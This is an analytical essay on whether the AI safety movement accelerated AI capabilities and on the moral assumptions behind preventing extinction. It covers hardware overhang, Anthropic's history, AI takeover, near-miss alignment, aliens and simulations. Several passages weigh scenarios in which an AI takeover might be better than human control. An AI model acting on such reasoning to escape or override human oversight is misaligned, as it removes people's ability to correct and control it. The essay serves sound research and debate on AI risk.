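The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from what safety researchers did inside OpenAI. Ellen, who describes his analysis as deliberately one-sided, draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao writes that Dario Amodei was overseeing a safety project on learning from human feedback and wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model, to train larger ones, including GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

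Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay the model's release to allow time to make it safe. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

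The plan depended on rivals not following. But in January 2020, Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Hao reports that this release persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. Delaying a release did not always help. OpenAI held back GPT-2's code for about nine months, but an outsider, Connor Leahy, could train his own version from the published description.

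Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by "at least a few years". He relies on Hao's finding that no other company in Silicon Valley spent heavily on scaling until ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese researcher also told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion without a clear idea of what it would build. Ellen thinks Microsoft might not have invested in OpenAI without GPT-2, because Bill Gates was unconvinced until he saw an improved version of the model in April 2019.

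### Whether others would have done it anyway

The case against large acceleration is that somebody would have built similar systems soon afterwards anyway, because computing power was getting cheaper and companies wanted useful language software. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defender of the RLHF work pointed out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT. Radford's method of training it on large amounts of text had no connection to alignment either. The defender also argued that ChatGPT succeeded because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

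Hao's account partly supports this. GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to build bigger models, and researchers at Google and Meta wanted to do the same but could not get their leaders' approval. But the account shows that approval could take years. Google's head of AI research asked for a single giant model after GPT-3, and his superiors refused until ChatGPT alarmed them.

The same defender conceded that the better argument against safety-minded researchers is about their role in training language models, not RLHF. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the excuse that others would soon have done the same work. It argues that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it may appear to, so a merely plausible excuse is not enough.

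### Anthropic and the movement of staff

In 2021, Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Hao reports that they had lost trust in Altman and wanted more control over how AI developed. They were also in a hurry because, under the scaling laws, each new generation of models would cost more to train. Wealthy donors from the safety movement invested early, and Amazon later put in $8 billion.

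Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But by April 2023, it was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. Schmied wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had taken the lead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure than he would like. He accepted that its researchers had sped up capabilities, for example through Amodei's work on early GPT models. But he thought this harm was smaller than the value of things a leading AI company can do unusually well, such as studying alignment in the most advanced models and sharing evidence of danger. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined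 it without Anthropic, but he warned that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Carlsmith was about to start work there, and he discussed how this might affect his judgement.

His own move is an example of safety-minded people joining AI companies, and he acknowledged the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the movement's talent. People who change companies also bring ideas with them. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models.

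These cases show how people trained in AI safety can add to capabilities, but not how often they do. A useful survey would follow everyone who took a safety course or received a safety grant, record who later worked on capabilities, and estimate how many would have done so without the course or grant. It would also need to distinguish people who joined an AI company to work on safety, as Carlsmith did, from those who joined to make its models more capable.

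### The published estimates

The first four estimates in the table come from *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the comments under it.

| Cause | Estimated speed-up | How the person reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 week if the rise lasts one year | Informal judgement about how investment affects progress |
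| ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | Overall judgement, made without much thought |
| ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | A critic's guess of $10 billion in extra investment, aimed more directly at AGI than most, plus a small chance of a huge effect on racing |
| OpenAI's existence | At least a few years, for a ChatGPT-like product | Ellen's guess from the history of who was scaling |

Christiano's two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. To support the $10 billion figure, he assumed that this total varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of the variation depends on which products succeed. That half comes to $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of it. The critic later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after learning that it had reached 100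 million users in two months. Another commenter thought the investment totals were inflated. If so, $10 billion would be a larger share of the true total and would speed AI up more.

The estimates overlap, so adding them would count some months more than once. One commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. The company's whole impact depends on each founder, so adding their separate effects counts that impact twice. Likewise, DeepMind may have needed both Yudkowsky's introduction and Thiel's money, and Anthropic could not have split from OpenAI if OpenAI had never existed.

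Gan's model allows a speed-up to be compared with safety gains, because it estimates how much losing a month raises the risk of catastrophe. The increase is about 0.6 percentage points in the scenario with a 10% risk and 2.1 points in the scenario with a 75% risk. A speed-up of 12 weeks, the middle of the critic's range, would therefore raise the risk by between 1.6 and 5.7 points, and a speed-up of four days by between 0.1 and 0.3 points. These figures are probably too high, because Gan's values apply to months when AI is already close to surpassing people. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, since few people were then working to reduce the risk.

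### The argument about spare computing power

Some people at OpenAI believed that faster progress would make AI safer. If AI developed slowly while chips kept improving, the world would build up a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power that somebody could suddenly use to run or train much more powerful AI. Building large models early would use up the spare computing power, so later progress would be more gradual and give people time to adapt.

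Christiano has written that this effect looks real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighs all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. He also thought it would be much better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer spending only $1 billion can still increase its spending very quickly. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

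Suppose, with invented numbers, that early scaling brings the most dangerous AI forward by six months but makes the final, risky stage of development three months longer. People would have nine fewer months before that stage and three more during it. This is worthwhile if a month in the final stage is worth more than three earlier months. It might be, because researchers in the final stage could study models close to the dangerous ones.

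Ellen objects that using more chips also causes companies to make more. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia expanded production. Altman later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in chip factories, which would add to the supply he had wanted to use up. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025) calls racing for this reason suicidal, because researchers are too far from solving alignment for a more gradual approach to save them.

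Evidence from other fields is of limited help. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies have not shown such an overhang. A reader replied that progress in other technologies usually depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The argument is strongest if the supply of chips does not respond to demand from AI. The growth of data centres and chip production after GPT-3 suggests that it does, so early scaling probably removed less of the overhang than its supporters hoped.

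### What the movement produced in return

The other side includes methods for aligning models, such as RLHF; organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR; company safety frameworks; and laws such as California's SB 53.

The frameworks show how hard it is to value such gains. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. Christiano thought such policies could reduce risk by creating urgency about safeguards, and that they made effective regulation more likely. Critics thought the policies let companies promise more than they delivered and implied that continued scaling was safe. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Any benefit from that pledge must therefore come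 from what it changed before then, including the rules it inspired elsewhere.

Anthropic's effect on legislation is also mixed. It supported the California safety bill SB 53, but Ellen criticises it for lobbying against parts of an earlier one, SB 1047.

These gains might also have happened without the movement. Ellen argues that customers and regulators would have forced any company to fix its models' more obvious faults, as Microsoft did after the public reaction to Sydney. If commercial pressure would have produced both the models and the fixes, the movement deserves less blame and less credit. But safety researchers make up a small share of the people advancing AI capabilities and a large share of those working on safety, so their absence would probably have delayed safety work more than capabilities work.

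### One history and no control group

Companies that had similar knowledge but did not scale up are the nearest thing to a control group. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, yet it held back, which supports the view that OpenAI's choices mattered. But ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour, so nobody can observe how much longer Google would have waited. Dated budget requests from Google and Meta would show how close each company was to scaling up before ChatGPT appeared.

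The AI safety movement probably made large language models arrive earlier, mostly through the people who worked at OpenAI. How much it sped up dangerous AI is much less clear, with guesses ranging from days to potentially years. Whether the movement has done net harm also depends on how much its safety work reduced the risk, which is just as uncertain.

In the invented case, the team can ask how much of its effect would happen anyway. Suppose, leaving out risk compensation, that there is an 80% chance that companies would soon make their models just as useful by other means, but only a 40% chance that they would get the same safety benefit. Then 60 of the 100 averted catastrophes, and a fifth of those caused by the speed-up, are due to publishing. In the full-speed scenario with a 75% risk, the net effect of publishing changes from −108 to +18 per million futures. If the two chances are swapped,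 the net effect in the 10% scenario changes from +43 to −14.

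## Checking the moral assumptions behind preventing extinction

So far the team has treated every averted catastrophe as equally good. But averting a catastrophe is good only if it leads to a better future than the catastrophe would have.

Suppose the catastrophe is a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls. Let the future under human control have a value of 1 and the future under AI control a value of a. Each averted takeover then gains 1 − a, and the value of publishing, per million futures, is

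(B(1 − c) − t·m)(1 − a)

In the scenario with a 10% risk, if developers lose 30% of the benefit by taking more risks, publishing prevents 13 catastrophes on balance. That is worth 6.5 human-controlled futures if a is 0.5, but it is as bad as losing 2.6 of them if a is 1.2. Bad results can also become good ones. In the full-speed scenario with a 75% risk and no extra risk-taking, publishing causes 108 more catastrophes than it prevents, which counts as a gain of about 22 human-controlled futures if a is 1.2.

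The ratio works only if the human-controlled future has a positive value. Otherwise the team should subtract the value of the AI future from the value of the human one. If the human future is worth −1 and the AI future −3, preventing the takeover gains 2, even though both futures are bad. If the catastrophe would leave no minds, preventing it gains the value of the human future.

### Whether the future holds more good than suffering

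In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that today's world spreads to other planets. Surveys suggest that most people are fairly content. But most farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably worse than not existing, and many small wild animals die in pain soon after birth.

Their model gives this future a positive value if it weights each creature by its number of neurons, and a negative value if it uses the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals far more weight. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth.

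Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument depends less on today's world. Future agents will have powerful tools, so the future will depend heavily on what those agents want. They might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we consider neutral, or the exact opposite of what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is unlikely because there are so many other things to want. They therefore expect future agents to spend more on creating happy minds than miserable ones. They conclude that spreading into space has positive expected value on most, though not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge outcomes by welfare.

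Agents who are indifferent to suffering can cause a great deal of it. People created factory farming because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering people cause would not have predicted it. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz describing why preventing extinction could have negative expected value.

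*Suffering-focused* views hold that preventing suffering, or at least the worst suffering, matters more than creating happiness. One argument for them starts with a world of very happy people who never suffer. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world in which vast numbers of people are tortured could be better, as long as it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Critics often reply that nobody can picture such large numbers, so our intuitions about them are unreliable. Suffering-focused authors answer that evolution may have biased us toward thinking life is worth the pain, because creatures that thought otherwise would have left fewer descendants.

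Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human future holds 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and that each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. The future is then worth 100 − 5w. When w is above 20, this is negative, so a lifeless universe would be better. But if an AI takeover would produce 8 units of suffering and no happiness, preventing it gains 100 + 3w, which is positive for any weight w. If the takeover would produce only 2 units of suffering, preventing it gains 100 − 3w, which does harm when w is above about 33.

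Even people who think a human future would be bad may therefore want to prevent a takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly expect that most others who might settle space if humanity did not, including uncontrolled AI, would do worse than our descendants by our own considered standards.

Another argument for preventing extinction is that our descendants could decide not to settle space if they found that doing so would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this little weight, because descendants good enough to refuse would probably have made settling space go fairly well anyway, while indifferent or malicious ones would not refuse. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* reaches the same conclusion. It recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives, and rejects increasing the risk of extinction.

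*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how much preventing extinction is worth if we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good. Common estimates of the value of survival assume that average lives will be good for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Yet the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts was close to chance after five years. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives it saves now. The preprint finds that some global health charities would then be more cost-effective than preventing extinction.

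That result holds only if the expected good and the expected bad almost exactly tie. With 10²⁴ future lives, a 50.01% chance that they are good and a 49.99% chance that they are equally bad gives an expected value of 2 × 10²⁰ good lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about what future agents will want, if it has any merit, would break the tie without forecasts of particular events.

### People who would never exist

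On the *total view*, creating a happy person makes the world better. On many *person-affecting* views, it adds no value, because someone who never exists loses nothing. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world population when the paper was written. Leaving out possible future people therefore makes preventing extinction much less valuable, but does not by itself make it bad.

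Preventing extinction can do more harm than good if one also holds that creating a miserable person is bad. Future suffering then counts against survival, but future happiness does not count in its favor. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and 100 trillion are still to come, a cautious estimate that *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes. If each miserable life is as bad as one premature death, survival does net harm when about one future life in 12,000 is miserable. The usual objection to this asymmetry is that it is hard to explain why a possible person's misery should matter when their happiness does not.

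Other reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on adding up welfare. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes theorists who think humanity's existence is valuable in itself. That view supports preventing a takeover that would kill everyone, but gives less reason to prevent one that would leave people alive without power.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also works out how long people should wait for safety research to lower the risk, if only those already alive count. Three quantities determine the answer in his simplest model with time:

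- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research halves the risk each year, r is 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait just under four years. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19% and the wait is about nine years. If it lowers the risk by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so people should launch at once despite a 50% chance that everyone dies, because waiting would lose more lives than it saved.

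Other assumptions change the length of the wait. Bostrom also tries models in which extra years matter less as life gets longer, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. These models favour somewhat longer waits. Giving priority to people who are badly off shortens the wait, because the old and sick have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

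In a more detailed model, safety research progresses fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system. The best course in this model is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so work that speeds up AGI may do good if a pause follows. A badly run pause may do harm, for example because an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military.

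In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. The analysis leaves out future generations and digital minds.

In the invented case, publishing the method brings AI forward by about seven hours, during which about 50,000 people die. If superintelligence would have saved them, and a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people, arriving seven hours sooner saves as many lives as averting a catastrophe in about six of every million futures. In the 10% scenario, extra risk-taking would then have to cancel more than 49% of the method's benefit, rather than 43%, for publishing to do net harm. Counting only existing people changes the team's verdict only when the benefits and harms of publishing are already close.

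### Human control or AI control

*Quotes* includes a passage in which Karnofsky considers whether an AI takeover might have been a good thing. AI systems might turn out to be "the side we wish we were", in which case alignment would keep an unsophisticated species in charge of the universe forever, imposing its mistakes on everyone else.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to prefer humans to other agents. The values we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely than other agents to share them. This argument is weaker for an AI system trained on human writing than for one that learned nothing from people, but learning what people value does not make a system share those values.

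The value of a human-controlled future also depends on who is in control. Suppose there is a 70% chance that benevolent people are in charge and the future is worth 1, a 20% chance that closed-minded people are and it is worth 0.2, and a 10% chance that cruel people are and it is worth −2. The expected value is 0.7 + 0.04 − 0.2, or 0.54. If the AI future is worth 0.3, then a, the ratio of the AI future's value to the human future's, is about 0.56, and averting a takeover is good. But if cruel rulers would produce a future worth −5, the human future is worth only 0.24, so a rises to 1.25 and averting a takeover is bad.

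The team's method might also change these chances, because it makes models obey whoever controls them. Safeguards against illegitimate orders would make cruel rule less likely, which would raise the value of the human future and lower *a*.

### AI systems whose welfare matters

A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. If AI systems are moral patients, a future under their control could contain an enormous amount of good, and *a* might be above 1. If they are not, and no other minds survive, that future contains no welfare, and *a* is 0 on views that count only welfare.

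The value of the human future depends on this too, because people might create vast numbers of AI workers. Suppose there are 100 AI workers for every person, each worker counts for a tenth as much as a person, and average welfare is 1 for people and u for workers. The weighted total for each person and their 100 workers is then 1 + 10u, which is negative whenever u is below −0.1, even if every person is happy.

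Brauner and Grosse-Holz say it is unclear whether digital minds would be happy or miserable by default. They suggest that evolution may have pushed animals to feel pain more intensely than pleasure, and that designers of digital minds would not face the same pressure. Designers who cared even slightly about the minds' welfare would probably prefer to make them happy. Farm animals are a reason for doubt, since many people care about them and still buy factory-farmed meat.

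Having moral status is not enough to justify putting an AI system in control, because a system whose welfare matters could still treat other AI systems cruelly. If the models trained with the team's method are moral patients, making them obedient might frustrate their desires or might give them desires they can easily satisfy. Nobody knows which, so the team should account for the models' own welfare separately.

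### Near misses

Almost aligning an AI system could be worse than failing completely. A system whose goals don't involve minds might create few of them, while one that has learned almost all of what people value might create a great many and get one crucial detail wrong. In such a *near miss*, the system might, for example, aim to keep people alive regardless of whether they suffer.

A simple programming error can also reverse a goal. While OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, a mistake changed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what human raters liked least. A powerful system with that fault might produce the worst outcomes it could find. Hostile agents could cause harm too, by threatening what a well-aligned system is meant to protect.

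Suppose complete failure is worth 0, success 1 and a near miss −3. If k of the 100 catastrophes the method averts become near misses and the rest become successes, the total gain is (100 − k) − 3k, or 100 − 4k. Averting them does net harm if more than 25 become near misses. If a near miss were worth −99, two would be enough.

These numbers show how a near miss could reverse the result, but they don't measure how likely one is. Some safety research makes near misses rarer, for instance by checking for reversed rewards before training starts. Researchers can also aim to build systems that do only limited tasks, which would not need a complete account of human values. The worry about near misses applies most to projects that try to give a very powerful system all of humanity's values at once.

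### Surviving and flourishing

Even if survival is good, it may matter less than what comes afterwards. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S (*surviving*) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F (*flourishing*) is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is 10% as good as the best achievable one. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, given survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Improving it from 10% to 12.5% of the best future's value would add as much as removing all the risk.

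He adds that futures saved from catastrophe may be worse than average, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated. He mainly doubts whether anyone can do much to improve flourishing, so he gives the two kinds of work similar priority instead of ranking flourishing higher. The series is mostly about making good futures better, though he thinks people should take the risk of vast suffering seriously.

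The team originally estimated that its method would raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. Using MacAskill's numbers, that adds 0.0001 × 0.1, or 0.00001. Lowering F by one part in 8,000 would cancel this gain. The method could do that much damage by making it slightly easier for a bad ruler to hold on to power, and the team would not notice if it only counted catastrophes.

### How people who study the question divide

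Writers disagree about whether the future's value is positive or negative, and how large it is. MacAskill says the figures in his example are close to his own views, which puts the future's value above zero but far below the best achievable. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* notes that prioritizing extinction prevention depends on assuming that human survival and expansion have a highly positive expected value, and questions that assumption.

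In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or improving the future. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025), zdgroff wrote that the future's value seemed positive, "but not robustly so". He thought improving the future was more robustly good, if people can do it, and suspected it was not much harder than reducing the risk of extinction. Comments like this show which positions people hold, but not how common each one is. A useful survey would ask separately about the value of a human future, the value of an AI-controlled future and how much weight to give suffering, because two people may give the same overall answer for opposite reasons.

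### Changing one assumption at a time

The team should write down its value assumptions, change each one while keeping the others fixed, and mark those where the change reverses its verdict. The table does this for publishing in the 10% risk scenario, where the method averts 70 catastrophes after accounting for extra risk-taking and the speed-up causes 57. All the values are invented. The starting values are 1 for the human future and 0.3 for the AI future.

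| Assumption changed | New value | Net effect, per million futures | Verdict reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +9.1 | – |
| Suffering counts for more | Human future −0.5, AI future 0 | −6.5 | Yes |
| Only people alive today count | A catastrophe kills everyone, and arriving sooner saves lives | About +19 | No |
| Cruel rulers would do more harm | Human future 0.24 | −0.8 | Yes |
| AI systems would have rich, happy lives | AI future 1.2 | −2.6 | Yes |
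| Some averted catastrophes become near misses | 5% become near misses, each worth −3 | −4.9 | Yes |

The row that counts only existing people measures the effect in catastrophes. The others measure it in human-controlled futures of the starting value.

A more effective method would help with near misses, because its larger benefit could outweigh a few bad results. But if the AI future is better than the human one, preventing more takeovers would do more harm. The team would then have to change its goal, for example by working on who controls AI or on how AI systems treat other minds.

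The team should also change assumptions in pairs. The estimate for publishing stays positive if the team only lowers the value of the human future from 1 to 0.6, or only raises the value of the AI future from 0.3 to 0.7, but it turns negative if the team makes both changes.

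## Deciding how much weight to give aliens, simulations and other cosmic arguments

The team has assumed in its calculations so far that if Earth's civilisation ends, nobody else will use the space it might have settled. The team has also assumed that it lives in the real world, not a simulation, and that its choices matter only through what they cause. There are three arguments for doubting these assumptions, and accepting any of them would change which AI safety work looks most valuable.

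### If aliens fill the space we leave empty

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Life on Earth probably had to get through several *hard steps*, changes so unlikely that most planets never complete them all. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them grows as the available time to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. Some small stars last for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. According to the paper's calculations, more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

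The proposed explanation for our early arrival is that *grabby* aliens are filling the universe. They expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from emerging there. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before they reached it. We do not see them coming because, at that speed, they would arrive soon after we could first see them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

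If that is right, human extinction costs less, because someone else would eventually use much of the space. Let the human future be worth 1. If aliens would use a share s of the space our descendants would have used, and their use has a value of v relative to ours, the loss from extinction is

1 − s·v

Suppose s is 0.9, since aliens would arrive later and some galaxies might be out of reach by then. If v is 0.5, the loss is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. If v is 1.2, the loss is 1 − 1.08, or −0.08, so extinction would be a slight gain in the long run. The loss becomes negative when v is above about 1.11.

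Nobody has evidence about what aliens value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our descendants are more likely than other agents to share our considered values, which suggests that v is below 1. Someone who is unsure can average the possible values of v, weighted by their probability. With an 80% chance that v is 0.5 and a 20% chance that it is 1.2, the average is 0.64 and the loss from extinction is about 0.42. So the possibility that aliens would do better than us is not enough by itself to make extinction good. The formula also leaves out the deaths of people alive today.

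The discount applies only to catastrophes that leave space empty. Schmied points out that AI would most likely expand through the universe too, which would keep the aliens out. If the AI's future is worth 0.3, the loss from a takeover is 0.7 however good the aliens are. If v is 0.5, a pandemic that killed everyone and left no AI behind would lose only 0.55. This is a reason to prioritise work on what kind of AI leaves Earth over work on other causes of extinction.

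The possibility of aliens also favours improving the future over merely securing it. In MacAskill's example, removing all risk to survival adds 2% of the best future's value, and perfecting the future adds 72%. If aliens would take over 90% of the space after our extinction and use it as well as we would, removing the risk adds only 0.2%, while perfecting the future still adds 72%.

These conclusions depend on estimates based on one planet's history and an apparently empty sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving signs that astronomers would notice. In that case, the empty sky is weaker evidence about how fast aliens expand. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility, and predict that astronomers would then find long circular arcs in the sky, where alien regions end. How much would be lost through extinction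 depends less on whether aliens are visible than on how they use the matter they reach. Aliens who spread quietly and leave most matter untouched would have a low s.

### If we live in a simulation

In 2003, Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us, almost none of those that could run many choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The argument for the last claim compares the numbers of simulated and real people. If 1,000 simulated people believe they live in the early 21st century for every real person who does, and nothing distinguishes the two groups, someone with that belief has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

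*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a later estimate by Bostrom of about a 20% chance that we live in a simulation. Riley Harris, in a *Summary* of Teruji Thomas's paper *Simulation Expectation*, stresses that the argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people.

Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that if we have many simulated copies who choose as we do, each copy repeats the help we give to those around us. But simulating an advanced civilisation would take enormous computing power, so most simulations probably end early and few copies can affect a distant future.

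Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 billion people live in the real near term and that the real far future contains 10³⁰ lives. One in a billion of those future lives, or 10²¹ in total, are simulated people who believe they live in our time. An action aimed at the near term gives each person one unit of benefit. An action aimed at the far future gives a millionth of a unit per life, because its effects are hard to predict.

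- Without simulations, the far-future action does 10²⁴ units of good and the near-term action does 10¹⁰, so the far-future action is 10¹⁴ times as good.
- With simulations, the near-term action also helps the 10²¹ simulated people, and the far-future action is only about 1,000 times as good.
- With a 1% chance that the simulations exist, it is about 100,000 times as good.

Assuming a larger future does not restore the far future's original advantage over the short term, because a larger future also contains more simulated people. Tomasik similarly concludes that targeting the far future is plausibly still several orders of magnitude more important than helping in the short term, but that the gap is much smaller than people often assume.

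On this argument, AI strategy should give more weight to what AI does over the next few decades, including accidents and the treatment of animals and AI systems, and less to who controls distant galaxies. Preventing extinction still has the value of saving people alive now.

Some people reply that we should act as if we are not simulated, because our actions matter much more if we aren't. Tomasik quotes a version of this reply about a man who believes he is Napoleon. The man should act like Napoleon even if everyone else with that belief is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a lot if he is right. This reply gives a reason for the far future to keep some weight, but it leaves out the good that simulated people can do for one another.

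A stronger objection is that many simulations may contain very few people. Robin Hanson imagines a one-night simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium that includes only the guests and a few people visible from the building, so a guest who sent money abroad would help nobody.

Advanced AI might make such simulations possible, so the argument also bears on what people should do with it. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that building simulations could lead to the end of our own world if it is one, which is a reason to doubt they are worth building. If other civilisations reason the same way, simulations may be rare, and we are more likely to be real.

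### If similar minds make similar choices

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) adapts a game from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. Yet the players get $38 each if they all cooperate, compared with $5 each if they all defect.

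If the players were exact copies of one another, they would all make the same choice, so a player who cooperated could expect $38. Weaker similarity can also be enough to favor cooperating. If a player's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by x, that player's expected winnings rise by $38x, which exceeds the $5 given up when x is above about 13%. Philosophers disagree about whether players should count their own choice as evidence of what the others will do. On *causal decision theory*, only the effects of an action matter, so each player should defect.

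A vast universe probably contains many civilisations that reason as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that we should help to fulfil their values when we give up little by doing so, because if we help them, that is evidence that they are helping us. In his example, a person who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little of it remains. That person can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit, or create a happy, artistic society that is worth 100 units to people elsewhere with other values. Someone far away who cares mainly about art may face the reverse choice, and both gain if each helps the other.

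This favours AI systems that cooperate and give weight to many values. Oesterheld suggests that research on how AI systems make decisions could be among the most effective interventions. He warns against building a guess about alien values into an AI, because if the theory is wrong, the result would be much worse than giving the AI our own values. A safer plan is to build an AI that can work out the compromise for itself and abandon it if there is nobody to cooperate with. Its starting values would still influence the compromise.

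*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives further reasons for building cooperative AI. Bostrom defines a *cosmic host* as the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, simulators or gods. He thinks one probably exists, and that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to respect its norms. He concludes that we should try to build AI that is a good cosmic citizen, meaning that it is cooperative, modest and respectful of those norms.

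The host's likely view of AI safety work is less clear. Bostrom suggests that the host may dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and the pause ends on its own as rivals catch up. In the other, campaigners win a global ban on running advanced models, which may become permanent. The host would have more reason to object to the ban.

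Whether the host would want us to solve alignment depends on what misaligned AI systems are like. Human desires are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for sure than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AI systems tend to have competing goals that require endless resources, the host may prefer aligned AI. But if failed alignment usually produces the same goal everywhere, and the host consists mostly of AI systems with that goal, it may prefer that we fail.

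*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's idea, sets out the assumptions that the idea needs. Among other things, advanced civilisations must be rational, be able to coordinate and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. The critique adds that correlated choices support cooperation only if the correlation is strong enough, and that civilisations with very different minds may reason too differently for this.

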